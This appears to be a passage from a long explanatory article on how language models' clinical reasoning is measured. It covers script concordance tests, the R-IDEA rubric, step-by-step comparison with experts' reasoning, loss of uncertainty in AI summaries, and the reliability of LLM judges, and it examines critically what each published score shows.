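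The wording of the scale makes this worse. Wan and colleagues define −1 as "less likely", while Fournier and colleagues suggest "unlikely" for the same point, under a heading about what the hypothesis would become. Suppose a doctor puts the chance of embolism at 60% before the X-ray and 45% afterwards. Under Wan's wording she should answer −1, because embolism has become less likely. Under Fournier's she could honestly answer 0, "neither likely nor unlikely", because a 45% chance isn't "unlikely". Students usually learn the convention from sample items or a briefing, but some still get it wrong. In Wan's study, two third-year students reasoned correctly but picked the wrong rating, apparently because they confused the two ends of the scale.

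### Ten models and 750 items

McCoy and colleagues gave the test to language models in *Assessment of Large Language Models in Clinical Reasoning* (NEJM AI, 2025). They assembled 750 items from ten datasets covering several countries and specialties. Nine of the datasets had not been public before, so the models had probably not seen most of the items in training. The team compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents (doctors in specialist training) and 300 attending physicians (fully trained specialists).

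The published study covers ten models, against four in the preprint. PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?* lists these scores from the published version:

| Model | Score (%) |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.8 |
| GPT-4o | 63.9 |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 58.2 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1 |

Models equalled or beat students on several of the examinations, but none reached the level of senior residents or attending physicians. Accounts differ on which students they matched. Pittman's *Teaching AI to Think Like a Clinician*, an article for a medical education company, says the models outperformed medical students. The Gateway, the University of Alberta's student newspaper, interviewed McCoy for *Medical AI lacks clinical reasoning, U of A researcher finds*. That article makes the narrower, safer claim that the models matched first- and second-year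 students but performed below senior students.

The preprint *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* stresses that models did much worse on this test than they usually do on multiple-choice exams. That comparison is weak because partial credit keeps even experts' scores well below 100%. The gap between the models and senior doctors who took the same tests is better evidence.

The pattern of answers is more informative than the total scores. McCoy and colleagues report "striking overconfidence", with models "disproportionately favoring extreme belief shifts". Models tuned for reasoning also chose 0, meaning no change, too rarely. According to The Gateway, about 30% of the items contained a finding that should not have changed the hypothesis, and the models treated such findings as significant about 90% of the time.

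If that figure is right, the models lose many marks on these items. Suppose that, for an irrelevant finding, a panel casts 1, 3, 9, 2 and 0 votes for the answers −2 to +2. Any answer other than 0 then earns at most a third of a mark. A model that makes this mistake on 90% of the irrelevant findings, which are 30% of the test, would lose between 18 and 27 points out of 100 on them. The best model, o3, fell 32 points short of full marks. But the 90% describes the models as a group, and doctors lose marks on these items too, so the calculation doesn't show how much of the gap between o3 and the doctors comes from irrelevant findings.

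The Gateway's report that human clinicians recognised and ignored these distractions also needs careful reading. If a finding counts as irrelevant because that was the panel's most popular answer, the panel as a whole gets the item right by definition. It would be fairer to compare AI with residents and students who were not on the panel, using their rate of false alarms on the same findings.

"Overconfidence" may not be the right word for what the models did. A rating of +2 means that a finding is strong evidence for a diagnosis, not that the diagnosis, or even the rating, is certain. A model could give many extreme ratings because it overestimates how much findings matter, or because it uses "much more likely" where a doctor would write "more likely".

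The study also prompted the suggestion that training models to reason step by step makes them worse at this task. The University of Alberta's *Doctors still outperform AI in clinical reasoning, study shows* (2025) says that some recent improvements in AI reasoning made the overconfidence worse. In the preprint, the reasoning model o1-preview scored below GPT-4o, which has no such training. But in the published version, the reasoning model o3 came first, and two others, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, scored well below it. Reasoning training may affect how models use the rating scale, but it doesn't determine their total score.

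Results from other formats make the totals harder to interpret. Brodeur and colleagues tested OpenAI's o1 series against physicians, and a table in the supplement to *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026) gives their results. The AI scored 89% on management reasoning and the physicians 34%. On script concordance items, o1-preview didn't reach the level of a senior resident. The test may reveal a weakness that longer case answers hide, or it may penalize a habit that does little harm when a model can explain itself in sentences.

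### Real emergency records and newer models

Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *ER-Reason*, built a similar test from the notes of real emergency patients at a large academic hospital. Emergency physicians wrote 194 cases, each with three to five possible diagnoses. New evidence arrives in steps, such as a laboratory result and then a scan. At each step the model rates the evidence's effect on a diagnosis from −2 to +2 and ranks the diagnoses again. The cases contain 787 rating items in total. The evidence accumulates, as it does for a doctor on shift, whereas in a standard script concordance test the examinee considers each finding separately.

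Recruiting 15 emergency physicians for so much work would have been difficult. Two physicians rated each step independently instead, and another settled their disagreements, which left one consensus answer per item. Mehandru and colleagues compare a model's ratings with the consensus using a weighted kappa. It corrects for chance like ordinary kappa but counts near misses as less serious:

penalty for one answer = distance from the consensus rating / 4

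weighted kappa = 1 − (total penalty observed / total penalty expected by chance)

If the consensus on the woman's X-ray were −1, a model that answered −2 and one that answered 0 would each be one step away and be penalized 0.25. An answer of +1 would be penalized 0.5. This removes the oddity that a large shift in the right direction scores worse than no shift, but the score also no longer reflects that four of 15 doctors might have chosen 0.

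A 2026 revision of the benchmark covers eight models. Seven had weighted kappas between 0.65 and 0.69, among them o4-mini (0.69), GPT-5.2 (0.68) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.66). The eighth, Phi-4, had 0.54. These numbers are hard to judge because the paper doesn't give a weighted kappa for the two physicians. It reports that they chose exactly the same rating 52.6% of the time.

The ranking of diagnoses at the end of each case allows a better comparison. The two physicians' rankings correlated at 0.77. The models' rankings correlated less strongly with the physicians' consensus, at 0.63 for GPT-5.2, the highest of the eight models, and 0.44 for Phi-4. If anything, the models had the easier task, because a consensus should vary less than one physician's opinion.

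The tendency to avoid answering 0 seems to vary between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking made 737 non-zero updates on the 787 items. The same model without extended thinking made 418, and GPT-5.2 Thinking made 323. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the fewest, 318, yet its weighted kappa was 0.66, almost the same as the 0.65 for Claude with extended thinking. Two models can thus agree with physicians about equally well overall but differ widely in how often they answer 0. These counts also mean that McCoy's finding about reasoning models doesn't apply to all of them.

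Mehandru and colleagues conclude that the models' problem lies partly in how they revise beliefs, not only in what they know. They argue in part that diagnostic accuracy fell as evidence accumulated, probably because early mistakes carried forward. But when they gave the models all the evidence at once, as a check on medical knowledge, seven of the eight chose the right diagnosis less often. GPT-5.2 was right in 61% of cases this way and in 70% when it worked through the steps. If errors from earlier steps were the main problem, one would expect the models to do better with all the evidence at once. Accuracy may instead have fallen because cases with more steps are harder.

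Their other argument is that models improved when they could read a physician's rationale for the current step. GPT-5.2's weighted kappa rose from 0.68 to 0.80, and its accuracy on the final diagnosis rose from 70% to 83%. The rationales added no new facts about the patient, but some came close to giving away the answer. In one, the physician wrote that embolism doesn't typically cause abdominal tenderness, "making it the least likely diagnosis". Mehandru and colleagues acknowledge that the rationales may have helped partly by pointing the model to the diagnosis that mattered most. The gain is therefore an upper limit on what better reasoning could add, and the true figure is probably well below it.

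Extended thinking brought no clear benefit on these items. GPT-5.2 Thinking did about as well as GPT-5.2, and Claude ranked the diagnoses slightly worse with extended thinking than without it. The study didn't vary how long the models could think, so more time might have helped.

There is little evidence on newer models. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, its newest model in these studies. McCoy's items are due to join ARISE Network's public *Medical AI Superintelligence Test (MAST) Leaderboard*, but in May 2026 it still listed the script concordance test as "Coming soon". Future scores on the 750 items will also be harder to trust, because the benchmark is now public and developers may train on it, deliberately or not.

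### Scale use or poor belief revision?

The models' shortfall could have two causes. A model may update the likelihood of a diagnosis sensibly but convert that update badly into a rating from −2 to +2. This would matter little to a hospital, since doctors don't ask AI systems for such ratings. Or the model may treat an irrelevant finding as evidence for or against a diagnosis, which could lead a doctor to order the wrong scan.

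The way models use the scale could explain a good deal of the results. A model that agreed with the panel's majority about direction on every item, but always chose the extreme, would score 0.25 on the X-ray item and similar fractions on many others. Models might also neglect 0 partly because of its wording. Literally, 0 means that a finding has no effect, but almost any fact about a patient shifts a probability slightly. A doctor who thinks that a finding moves the chance of a clot from 40% to 41% will call that no change, while a model that interprets the scale literally might answer +1. That wouldn't explain answers of +2 to irrelevant findings, so it matters how many of the false alarms were extreme.

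McCoy's team could test part of this with the answers it already has, by merging −2 with −1 and +2 with +1 and then rescoring. On the X-ray item, the panel's votes would become 10 for "less likely", 4 for "no change" and 1 for "more likely", with credits of 1, 0.4 and 0.1. The model that answered −2 would rise from 0.25 to 1, and one that answered 0 would drop from 0.5 to 0.4. If the gap between models and residents mostly closes, the models had the direction right but overstated the size of the shift. If the gap stays the same, the models misjudged direction or relevance. The residents' answers need rescoring too, because some residents will also have overused the extremes.

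Merging doesn't help when a model interprets 0 too literally. An evaluator could instead drop the scale and ask for probabilities. In one session the model estimates the probability before the X-ray that the woman has an embolism, and in a fresh session it estimates the probability afterwards. The evaluator does this for all the items, then uses half of them to find the cut-offs that best convert the model's changes in probability into the panel's ratings. For example, changes of less than 5 percentage points might correspond to 0, and changes of 5 to 25 points to −1 or +1. The evaluator then applies those cut-offs to the other half.

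If the model now scores as well as residents treated in the same way, its beliefs were reasonable and it had misused the scale. But if it ranks findings in the wrong order, it is weighing the evidence badly, and no choice of cut-offs can correct that. For example, the woman's hay fever might move its estimate by 15 points and the X-ray by only 5. The evaluator should also repeat some vignettes with nothing added, because a model's estimate can vary by several points from one run to the next.

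No published study has done quite this, but *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) comes close. It used intensive-care patients' records to test how models' risk estimates changed with the evidence. Since the models gave risk estimates, the wording of a five-point scale can't explain the results. The models reacted more strongly to evidence that a patient's breathing was getting worse than to matched evidence that it was improving. A low estimate has more room to rise than to fall, which could produce such a difference by itself, but when the evidence was moderate or strong, the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for this. When a model's estimate changed, having its earlier judgement available made the new estimate less accurate more often than it improved it.

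Zeng and Zhang also kept the current evidence fixed and raised the earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90%. The models' new estimates rose by 26 percentage points on average. Whether that is too much depends on the earlier estimate, which a sensible doctor would weigh heavily if it summarised facts missing from the current record, but almost ignore if the record already included everything relevant. The models' faster reaction to worsening than to improvement is therefore the clearer sign of a fault, although a cautious doctor might also react faster to bad news.

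Together, these results make it unlikely that scale use is the whole explanation. The intensive-care study found poor updating without the scale, and ER-Reason found weaker agreement on the ranking of diagnoses, which doesn't depend on the −2 to +2 labels. Labels may explain some of the gap in McCoy's study, but how much is still unknown. Rescoring the existing answers would be an easy way to start finding out.

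### Can models replace the panel?

Expert panels are the expensive part of a script concordance test, so educators have tried using language models instead. *Teaching Clinical Reasoning in Health Care Professions Learners* (Hudon, Phan and colleagues, 2025) reported a trial with 25 second-year students in Montreal. The researchers included Charlin, who first described the test. ChatGPT-4o wrote 32 items, and six AI "experts" supplied the scoring key and the feedback. The six were three systems (ChatGPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Microsoft 365 Copilot), each used once with the course material and once without.

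Alpha was 0.76, and the students often found the AI feedback helpful. But no human panel answered the items, so the study doesn't support Hudon and colleagues' conclusion that models given the course material can reliably simulate expert reasoning. The versions given the course notes agreed more closely with the students than the others did, but the students had studied the same notes. On one item, about whether a normal oxygen level affects the likelihood of severe pneumonia, the students averaged only 0.15. Either most of them were wrong or the answer key was, and there is no way to tell which without doctors' answers. Every student got full marks on four other items, which covered only how useful a chest X-ray or the patient's history would be, so those items can't distinguish good reasoning from bad.

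Panels of models may also agree too much. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels*, a 2026 pilot study in pathology, used models to repeat a Delphi exercise, in which experts rate a series of statements to see where they agree. The 24 human experts reached agreement on 141 of 180 questions. Every model and setting produced more agreement. At the setting that makes its answers least variable, Llama 3's answers agreed with one another on all 180 questions, including the 39 on which the human experts had not agreed.

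Script concordance scoring depends on that kind of disagreement. If 15 runs of one model replaced the 15 doctors on the X-ray item and all answered −2, the key would give 1 point for −2 and 0 for any other answer. A doctor who answered −1, as most of the human panel did, would score 0.

In a student's practice test, that is a nuisance a teacher can correct. When a language model takes the test, the same key hides the fault that the test is supposed to find. A model that overrates evidence will score well against a key set by models that also overrate it, and it will score best if a version of it was on the panel. Using several developers' models helps only if their errors differ, and McCoy's results suggest that a tendency toward extreme ratings was common among models in 2025. Models could still draft items or flag ambiguous vignettes. To use them for scoring, an evaluator would need a human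 panel to answer at least a sample of the same items, and would have to compare the models' votes with the panel's on both the spread of opinion and the most popular answer.

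## Can an AI's written reasoning be scored?

A rating from −2 to +2 includes no reasons. To learn why a model suspects a clot in the woman who had the knee operation, an evaluator has to read what the model wrote, much as a supervisor reads a trainee's note. Medical educators have rubrics for scoring such notes, and researchers now use them on language models. Other researchers compare a model's reasoning with an expert's, step by step. Both methods score the reasoning a model writes down, not the process that produced its answer.

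### Rubrics made for trainees

*The IDEA Assessment Tool* (Baker, Ledley and colleagues, 2015) describes a way to score the notes medical students write when a patient is admitted to hospital. IDEA stands for interpretive summary, differential diagnosis, explanation of reasoning, and alternatives. The full tool has 15 items, some of which cover how completely the student reported the patient's story.

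In one study of the tool, 22 trained raters scored students' notes. Their agreement, measured by the intraclass correlation, was 0.53 for reporting, 0.64 for diagnostic reasoning and 0.63 for decision-making. The intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between notes rather than between raters, so a student's score depended quite heavily on who marked the note. Baker and colleagues recommended the tool for feedback and lower-stakes marking, but not for high-stakes decisions.

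IDEA also didn't spell out what a note had to contain to earn each point. *Development of a Clinical Reasoning Documentation Assessment Tool* (Schaye, Miller and colleagues, 2021) introduced a revised version, R-IDEA, that does. It has the same four parts and a maximum of 10 points.

| Part | Points | What earns them |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive summary | 0–4 | One point each for key risk factors, the main complaint, its time course, and precise medical descriptors or a unifying concept |
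| Differential diagnosis | 0–2 | 1 if the list or its ranking is only implied, 2 if both are explicit |
| Explanation of the lead diagnosis | 0–2 | One point per objective finding cited, up to two |
| Alternatives explained | 0–2 | One point per objective finding cited about at least one alternative, up to two |

Three physicians each scored the same 50 notes with R-IDEA, and their intraclass correlation was 0.84. That is a large improvement on the original IDEA, but some of it may come from the choice of raters, because all three had helped write R-IDEA after several rounds of discussing notes and settling their disagreements. In the first of those rounds, the developers used IDEA and reached 0.55, but they scored only 15 notes, so that estimate is very imprecise.

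The developers set 6 points as the threshold for high-quality documentation. Of 252 notes by residents and fellows (doctors training in a subspecialty), 53% reached it, and the average score was 5.75. The trainees averaged 3.37 points out of 4 for the summary but only 0.49 out of 2 for explaining alternatives.

The Assessment of Reasoning Tool covers more of the reasoning process. A committee of the Society to Improve Diagnosis in Medicine designed it for spoken case presentations. A teacher rates whether the trainee gathered information with hypotheses in mind, summarized the problem, ranked the possible diagnoses, chose sensible tests and reflected on their own thinking. In a later study, 152 teachers rated videos of staged presentations, and their scores in each area rose with their overall judgement of the trainee. This is some evidence that the areas belong together, but it doesn't show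 that two teachers would give the same trainee the same score.

The last area is the hardest to apply to a language model. Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) point out in *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that it works only if the speaker is sincerely describing her own doubts. A teacher can ask a trainee what might have misled her and judge the reply, but a model can easily generate "I may be giving too much weight to the surgery" whether or not that is true.

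### Scoring one note

Suppose a resident writes this about the woman:

> A 58-year-old woman has sudden breathlessness and sharp chest pain four days after knee surgery. Pulmonary embolism is most likely because of the recent surgery and the sudden onset. Pneumonia is less likely because she has no fever. A heart attack is least likely.

On R-IDEA, the summary earns 3 points, for the surgery, the breathlessness and the time course. A strict rater would withhold the fourth because the summary uses the everyday word "sharp" instead of "pleuritic", the medical term for pain that worsens on breathing in. A lenient rater might accept "sudden" as a precise descriptor. The differential is explicit and ranked, which earns 2 points. The resident gives two findings in favour of embolism, for another 2, and one finding against pneumonia, for 1. The total is 8, well above the threshold.

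She could reach 10 by writing "pleuritic" and adding that the chest X-ray shows no sign of pneumonia. Both changes earn the same number of points, even though the X-ray result is real evidence and the new word adds much less.

Suppose that her last three sentences had been: "Pneumonia is most likely, given the sharp pain and the recent hospital stay. Pulmonary embolism is less likely because her calves are not swollen. A heart attack is least likely." This note would also score 8. Its diagnosis is wrong, and normal calves do little to exclude a clot in the lungs, but R-IDEA has no item for either fault. Schaye and colleagues acknowledged that they rated how well a note demonstrated reasoning, not whether the reasoning was accurate, because they didn't have the patients' full charts. They expected a supervisor who knew the patient to judge both.

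The rubric would still catch the weak doctor from the first example who thinks "surgery means clot." He considers no other diagnosis, so he would probably write none down. He would lose both points for the differential, both for alternatives, and one of the two for explaining his lead diagnosis, finishing with about 4. When a trainee lists no alternative, it often means he didn't think of one. But if a model lists alternatives whenever someone asks for them, their presence is much weaker evidence of how it reasoned.

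### GPT-4 and o1-preview against physicians

*Clinical Reasoning of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Model Compared With Physicians* (Cabral et al., 2024) used R-IDEA to compare GPT-4 with 21 attending physicians and 18 residents. The 20 teaching cases each had four stages: the complaint and vital signs, further history, the physical examination, and test results. Each physician worked through one case and GPT-4 worked through all 20, writing and justifying a differential diagnosis at every stage.

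*Chatbot Outperformed Physicians in Clinical Reasoning in Head-To-Head Study* (Mitchell, 2024), the hospital's own account, gives median scores of 10 for GPT-4, 9 for attending physicians and 8 for residents. Diagnostic accuracy was similar in all three groups. According to MDedge, a medical news site, the researchers also found incorrect reasoning in 13.8% of GPT-4's responses, 12.5% of the attending physicians' and 2.8% of the residents'.

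The residents had the lowest R-IDEA scores but made the fewest reasoning errors. They may have written less, which would have given the raters fewer statements to reward or fault. Either way, a high R-IDEA score in this study did not guarantee sound reasoning.

GPT-4 is now an old model. The next step came from Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, which Science published in April 2026. They gave the same 20 cases to o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024, and compared its scores with those from Cabral's study. These are the numbers of perfect scores:

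| | Perfect R-IDEA scores | Share |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78 of 80 | 98% |
| GPT-4 | 47 of 80 | 59% |
| Attending physicians | 28 of 80 | 35% |
| Residents | 16 of 72 | 22% |

Brodeur and colleagues also measured a more directly useful outcome, whether o1-preview listed the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss. Cabral's team had identified these for 18 of the cases, given only the information available at triage. In the median case, o1-preview included 92% of them. Despite its nearly perfect scores for written reasoning, it was not significantly better at this than GPT-4, the attending physicians or the residents, though with 18 cases the study could easily have missed a real difference.

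In other experiments, the researchers scored answers more directly. On 143 difficult published cases, o1-preview's differential included the correct diagnosis 78% of the time. The researchers also tested the later o1 model on 76 real emergency patients. Physicians who didn't know which answers came from AI judged its triage diagnosis exact or very close in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two attending physicians. These results are better evidence than the R-IDEA scores that the models could diagnose well and not just write well, but they don't show that the written reasoning was sound.

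### The ceiling, and the thorough writer

OpenAI has replaced o1-preview several times, but a newer model could improve on its R-IDEA results in only two of the 80 responses. Because of this ceiling effect, these cases can no longer show whether models are getting better. Each part of the rubric also has a ceiling, so a response that cites two good reasons for suspecting an embolism earns the same 2 points as one that cites eight.

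The ceiling also makes the agreement between raters hard to interpret. Brodeur's two raters agreed on 79 of the 80 responses, with a kappa of 0.89. Suppose they had marked each response only as perfect or imperfect, and had agreed that 78 were perfect and one was imperfect but disagreed about the last. Kappa would have been 0.66. If each had instead marked just one response as imperfect, and not the same one, they would still have agreed on 78 of 80, but kappa would have been about zero. The reported 0.89 uses the full scale, but it must also depend on a handful of responses. In the same study, physicians rating the model's choice of tests agreed on 87% of cases, but kappa was only 0.26 because nearly all the ratings were favourable.

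The larger doubt is whether R-IDEA measures reasoning or thorough writing. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the Science paper, reports that the prompt asked o1-preview for a problem representation, a prioritised differential and a justification. These make up most of what R-IDEA scores. A model can follow such an instruction in full 80 times in a row, whereas a physician at the fourth stage of a practice case may think her reason for dismissing pneumonia is too obvious to write down. If she earned every other point but explained no alternative, she would score 8, the residents' median.

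Schaye and colleagues similarly think their trainees scored low on alternatives because they spent less time on that part, not because it requires a fundamentally different skill. If so, much of the gap between physicians and models could be a difference in effort.

An evaluator could test whether the gap in scores reflects reasoning or writing by showing physicians the rubric before they write, or by limiting both physicians and the model to 60 words. If physicians who know what earns points also score 10, the original gap came mostly from writing. If the model still does better under the word limit, it is at least better at choosing what to include. Thorough notes are still useful, since the next doctor needs to know why a colleague suspected a clot. But a hospital shouldn't treat a model's perfect R-IDEA scores as evidence that it reasons better than the physicians who scored 8.

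### Comparing a model's steps with an expert's

A second approach checks what the reasoning contains. The evaluator starts with an expert's reasoning about the same case, breaks both texts into separate statements and compares them. This gives two measures:

step accuracy = correct steps in the model's reasoning / all steps in the model's reasoning

recall = expert's reasons that appear in the model's reasoning / all the expert's reasons

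Suppose an expert gives four reasons for diagnosing embolism in the woman. The recent surgery and the sudden onset favour it, the lack of fever counts against pneumonia, and the clear X-ray counts against a collapsed lung. A model gives the first three reasons and correctly adds that a fast heart rate fits an embolism. It also wrongly states that sharp pain rules out a heart attack, when sharp pain only makes one less likely. Four of its five steps are correct, so its step accuracy is 80%. It included three of the expert's four reasons, so its recall is 75%.

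Each measure is easy to inflate on its own. A model that wrote only "recent surgery raises the risk of a clot" would have a step accuracy of 100% and a recall of 25%. One that listed every fact about every chest disease would have high recall, but a doctor reading the list would learn little about which facts mattered.

*MedCaseReasoning* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents 14,489 cases drawn from published case reports, with 897 reserved for testing. The team used a language model to separate each report into the patient's presentation, the clinicians' reasons and the diagnosis, and four physicians checked a sample of 100. DeepSeek-R1, the best open model they tested, found the right diagnosis in 48% of cases when allowed ten attempts. Its reasoning included, on average, 64% of the reasons the clinicians had given, a measure called recall. OpenAI's o3 reached 65% accuracy, but the team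 couldn't measure its recall because OpenAI didn't release the full reasoning trace.

The 64% is, if anything, too high, because Wu and colleagues scored the reasoning from a correct attempt whenever any of the ten attempts was right. The figure would be easier to interpret next to a human score. If a second clinician also mentioned only 64% of the first clinician's reasons, DeepSeek-R1 would be doing as well as a colleague.

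One of the paper's examples shows what recall misses. A patient developed psychosis after a liver transplant for Wilson disease, which causes copper to build up in the body. The diagnosis in the case report was schizophrenia, made after three other explanations were ruled out: a return of the Wilson disease, a side effect of the anti-rejection drug tacrolimus, and substance use or another illness. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, gave one of the three reasons and the wrong diagnosis. After Wu and colleagues trained it on case reports, it gave all three reasons and the right diagnosis.

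But the trained model also wrote that it had ruled out organ rejection from missed medication because the patient's tacrolimus level was low. This reasoning is backwards, since one would expect a low level in a patient who had missed doses. The model's recall is still 100%, because recall measures only how many of the expert's reasons the model gave.

Two other benchmarks take a similar approach. MedR-Bench has 1,453 cases (957 on diagnosis and 496 on treatment), with reference reasoning taken from case reports. MedThink-Bench has 500 medical questions in ten areas, each with an expert's step-by-step rationale divided into scoring points. Jiang and colleagues report that models on MedR-Bench had high step accuracy but left out critical steps. One would expect this from a fluent model, whose output rarely contains medical falsehoods but may omit the finding that decides the case. Jiang and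 colleagues also cite ExpertLongBench, a test covering nine professional fields including medicine. Models' answers on that test covered over two-thirds of the items on experts' checklists, but coverage was only weakly related to accuracy.

A long explanation is not a sign of a correct one, so the steps in an AI's reasoning need to be checked, not just counted. Bajwa, Hoyt and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance of DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 3 in Complex Medical Scenarios*, tested both models on 162 cases without answer options. DeepSeek R1, tested in March 2025, averaged 13.1 reasoning steps and got 81% right. Gemini 3 Pro, tested in early 2026, averaged 4.4 steps and got 89% right. Wrong answers typically came with longer reasoning, but the length probably didn't cause the errors, since harder cases may produce both.

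### A valid route the expert did not take

Comparing a model with one expert can unfairly lower the model's score when there is more than one good way to reach a diagnosis. Suppose the expert argues against pneumonia because the woman has no fever, and the model does so because her chest X-ray shows no sign of infection. The model's reason is at least as good, but its recall falls because its reason differs from the expert's.

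Wu and colleagues saw part of this problem. Case reports don't list every valid reason, so they did not penalise a model for giving reasons that the report lacks. That protects a model that adds a good reason to the expert's, but not one that replaces the expert's reason with another good one. Case reports may also be a poor record of how doctors reason, because the writers usually know the diagnosis before they start writing and can leave out hypotheses that led nowhere.

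Evaluators could instead score each reason by its purpose in the diagnosis. The item "says there is no fever" would become "gives a valid reason for thinking pneumonia less likely", and either answer would earn credit. They could also collect reasoning from several experts and require only the reasons that nearly all of them gave. Both remedies take more of the physicians' time, and the first requires a judge who can recognise a valid reason that isn't on the list.

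In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel (2026) tried to compare models' reasoning without an expert's reasoning as a reference. He turned 750 written explanations by five models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, into diagrams of findings and diagnoses, with arrows showing which findings support or count against which diagnoses. He then scored the similarity of pairs of diagrams from 0 to 1. The average was 0.488 when two models both diagnosed a case correctly and 0.484 when both were wrong.

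These numbers are weak evidence for Patel's conclusion that accuracy and the structure of reasoning are different things to measure, though the conclusion may be true. About 89% of the similarity score came from the general shape of the diagrams, such as how often an arrow of one type appeared, and only about 0.3% came from the findings and diagnoses they shared. When Patel shuffled the labels at random, the similarity was still 0.466. A measure that hardly responds to medical content can't show whether models that reach the right diagnosis reason alike. Patel reports these limits himself and adds that a firmer conclusion would need a more reliable measure and a comparison with clinicians.

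He also found that when the prompt told models to test each diagnosis against the evidence, their explanations contained about a third more of the reasoning that distinguishes one diagnosis from another, but their reasoning about similar cases didn't become more consistent. This matters for the rubrics because the amount of careful-looking reasoning a model writes depends partly on what the prompt asks for.

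### Persuasive explanations and lost doubts

A badly reasoned explanation does the most harm when it reads well. *CLExEval* (Ajmal, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing clues from 40 rare cases in stages to make five versions of each. GPT-4o-mini and a small medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, diagnosed every version. Physicians then scored the responses from 0 to 1 on seven qualities, including the correctness of the diagnosis, the depth of its justification and the clarity of the response.

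GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 95% to 32.5% as the clues disappeared. This drop is not a fault in itself, since a doctor would also do worse without the decisive test result. But the model's writing hardly got worse. In the version with the fewest clues, the average score for a correct diagnosis was 0.45, while GPT-4o-mini still scored 0.88 for communication. A good response to such a case would say plainly that the information doesn't settle the diagnosis.

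Justification scores correlated more strongly with a correct diagnosis than communication scores did (0.69 against 0.48 across all responses). Some of that may be a halo effect, because the same physicians scored the diagnosis and the justification, and may have been harder on arguments for a diagnosis they knew was wrong. Even so, GPT-4o-mini's justifications earned more than half marks when its diagnosis was wrong. Both models are old and small by current standards, so the size of the gap may not apply to newer ones. An evaluator could still use the method on any model by deleting the decisive clue and checking whether the explanation becomes less certain.

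Uncertainty can also disappear when a model rewrites what a doctor said. The fourth doctor in the first example diagnosed pneumonia but wrote that embolism remained possible. If an AI summary for the night shift lists only "pneumonia", the staff might not order the ultrasound the doctor had planned.

In *Possible or Definite?*, Du, Lu and Qu (2026) measured how often this happens. In 1,200 hospital documents, they marked 9,184 places where the writer expressed a degree of certainty about a finding or diagnosis. Their scale has five levels: certainly absent, probable, possible, undetermined, and mentioned only as something to check. They then asked three models (gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) to summarise the documents for another clinician or rewrite them for patients.

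Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time. They turned roughly two in five of the marked statements into definite ones. Telling them to preserve uncertain statements did not fully prevent the problem. A program did the marking, and it was right about 82% of the time in a sample that two authors checked. Its mistakes could therefore explain some of the apparent losses, but not most of them.

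R-IDEA gives points for committing to a most likely diagnosis but has no item for whether the note expresses the right amount of doubt. A summary could therefore overstate certainty, such as by changing "possible pneumonia" to "pneumonia", without losing any points.

### Can a language model do the scoring?

All of these methods need physicians' time, which is limited, so researchers often use an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's output. Wu and colleagues had o4-mini decide whether each of the expert's reasons appeared in a reasoning trace. *Large Language Model–Based Assessment of Clinical Reasoning Documentation* (2025) describes automated scoring of residents' notes at two American institutions, with clinicians' R-IDEA ratings as the standard. The scoring covers the differential diagnosis and the explanation of reasoning, but not the interpretive summary.

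Ajmal and colleagues tested whether AI judges can recognise bad reasoning by asking four models to mark 142 responses that physicians had given very low scores. Although the judges had the case, the rubric and the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o-mini passed 48% of the responses, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 passed 57% and Llama 3.1 8B passed 89%. HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, the only model specialised for medicine, passed every response that it scored. In one response, the reasoning mentioned signs of a blockage at the stomach's outlet, but the final answer placed the blockage in the next part of the gut. The automated judges gave it full marks, while the physicians gave it zero for the diagnosis.

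The study used no larger judges, which would probably do better. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) audited 21 judges, including frontier models from early 2026, using about 541,000 judgements. None of its three benchmarks is medical. On MT-Bench, where people and judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, every judge's raw agreement with people exceeded its kappa by 33 to 41 percentage points. The best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, agreed with people 85% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51.

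The gap between raw agreement and kappa varies by benchmark, averaging about 24 points on the second and 10 on the third, so it would be a mistake to subtract 33 to 41 points from every judge's agreement rate. The large gap on MT-Bench probably has more to do with ties than with balanced labels, the explanation Norman and colleagues give. Raw agreement leaves out every comparison that people called a tie, and kappa seems to include them. Balanced labels make chance agreement lower, as in the earlier example of 100 explanations. If people and judges had used MT-Bench's three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) equally often, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of about 0.77.

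The audit also found that Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on one benchmark and twentieth on another, so a judge that does well on general chat may do badly on medical notes. Two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each gave nearly the same verdicts when repeating the task but were noticeably influenced by which answer came first, so a consistent judge can still be biased. The judges showed almost no preference for longer answers, but thorough writing still has an advantage under R-IDEA because the rubric gives points for including more.

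Developers of medical benchmarks, including MedThink-Bench, sometimes report how well a judge's scores correlate with those of experts. Jiang and colleagues warn that correlation isn't the same as agreement. Suppose physicians give three notes R-IDEA scores of 4, 6 and 8, and a judge gives them 6, 8 and 10. The correlation is perfect, but the judge scores every note two points too high and puts the weakest one over the threshold.

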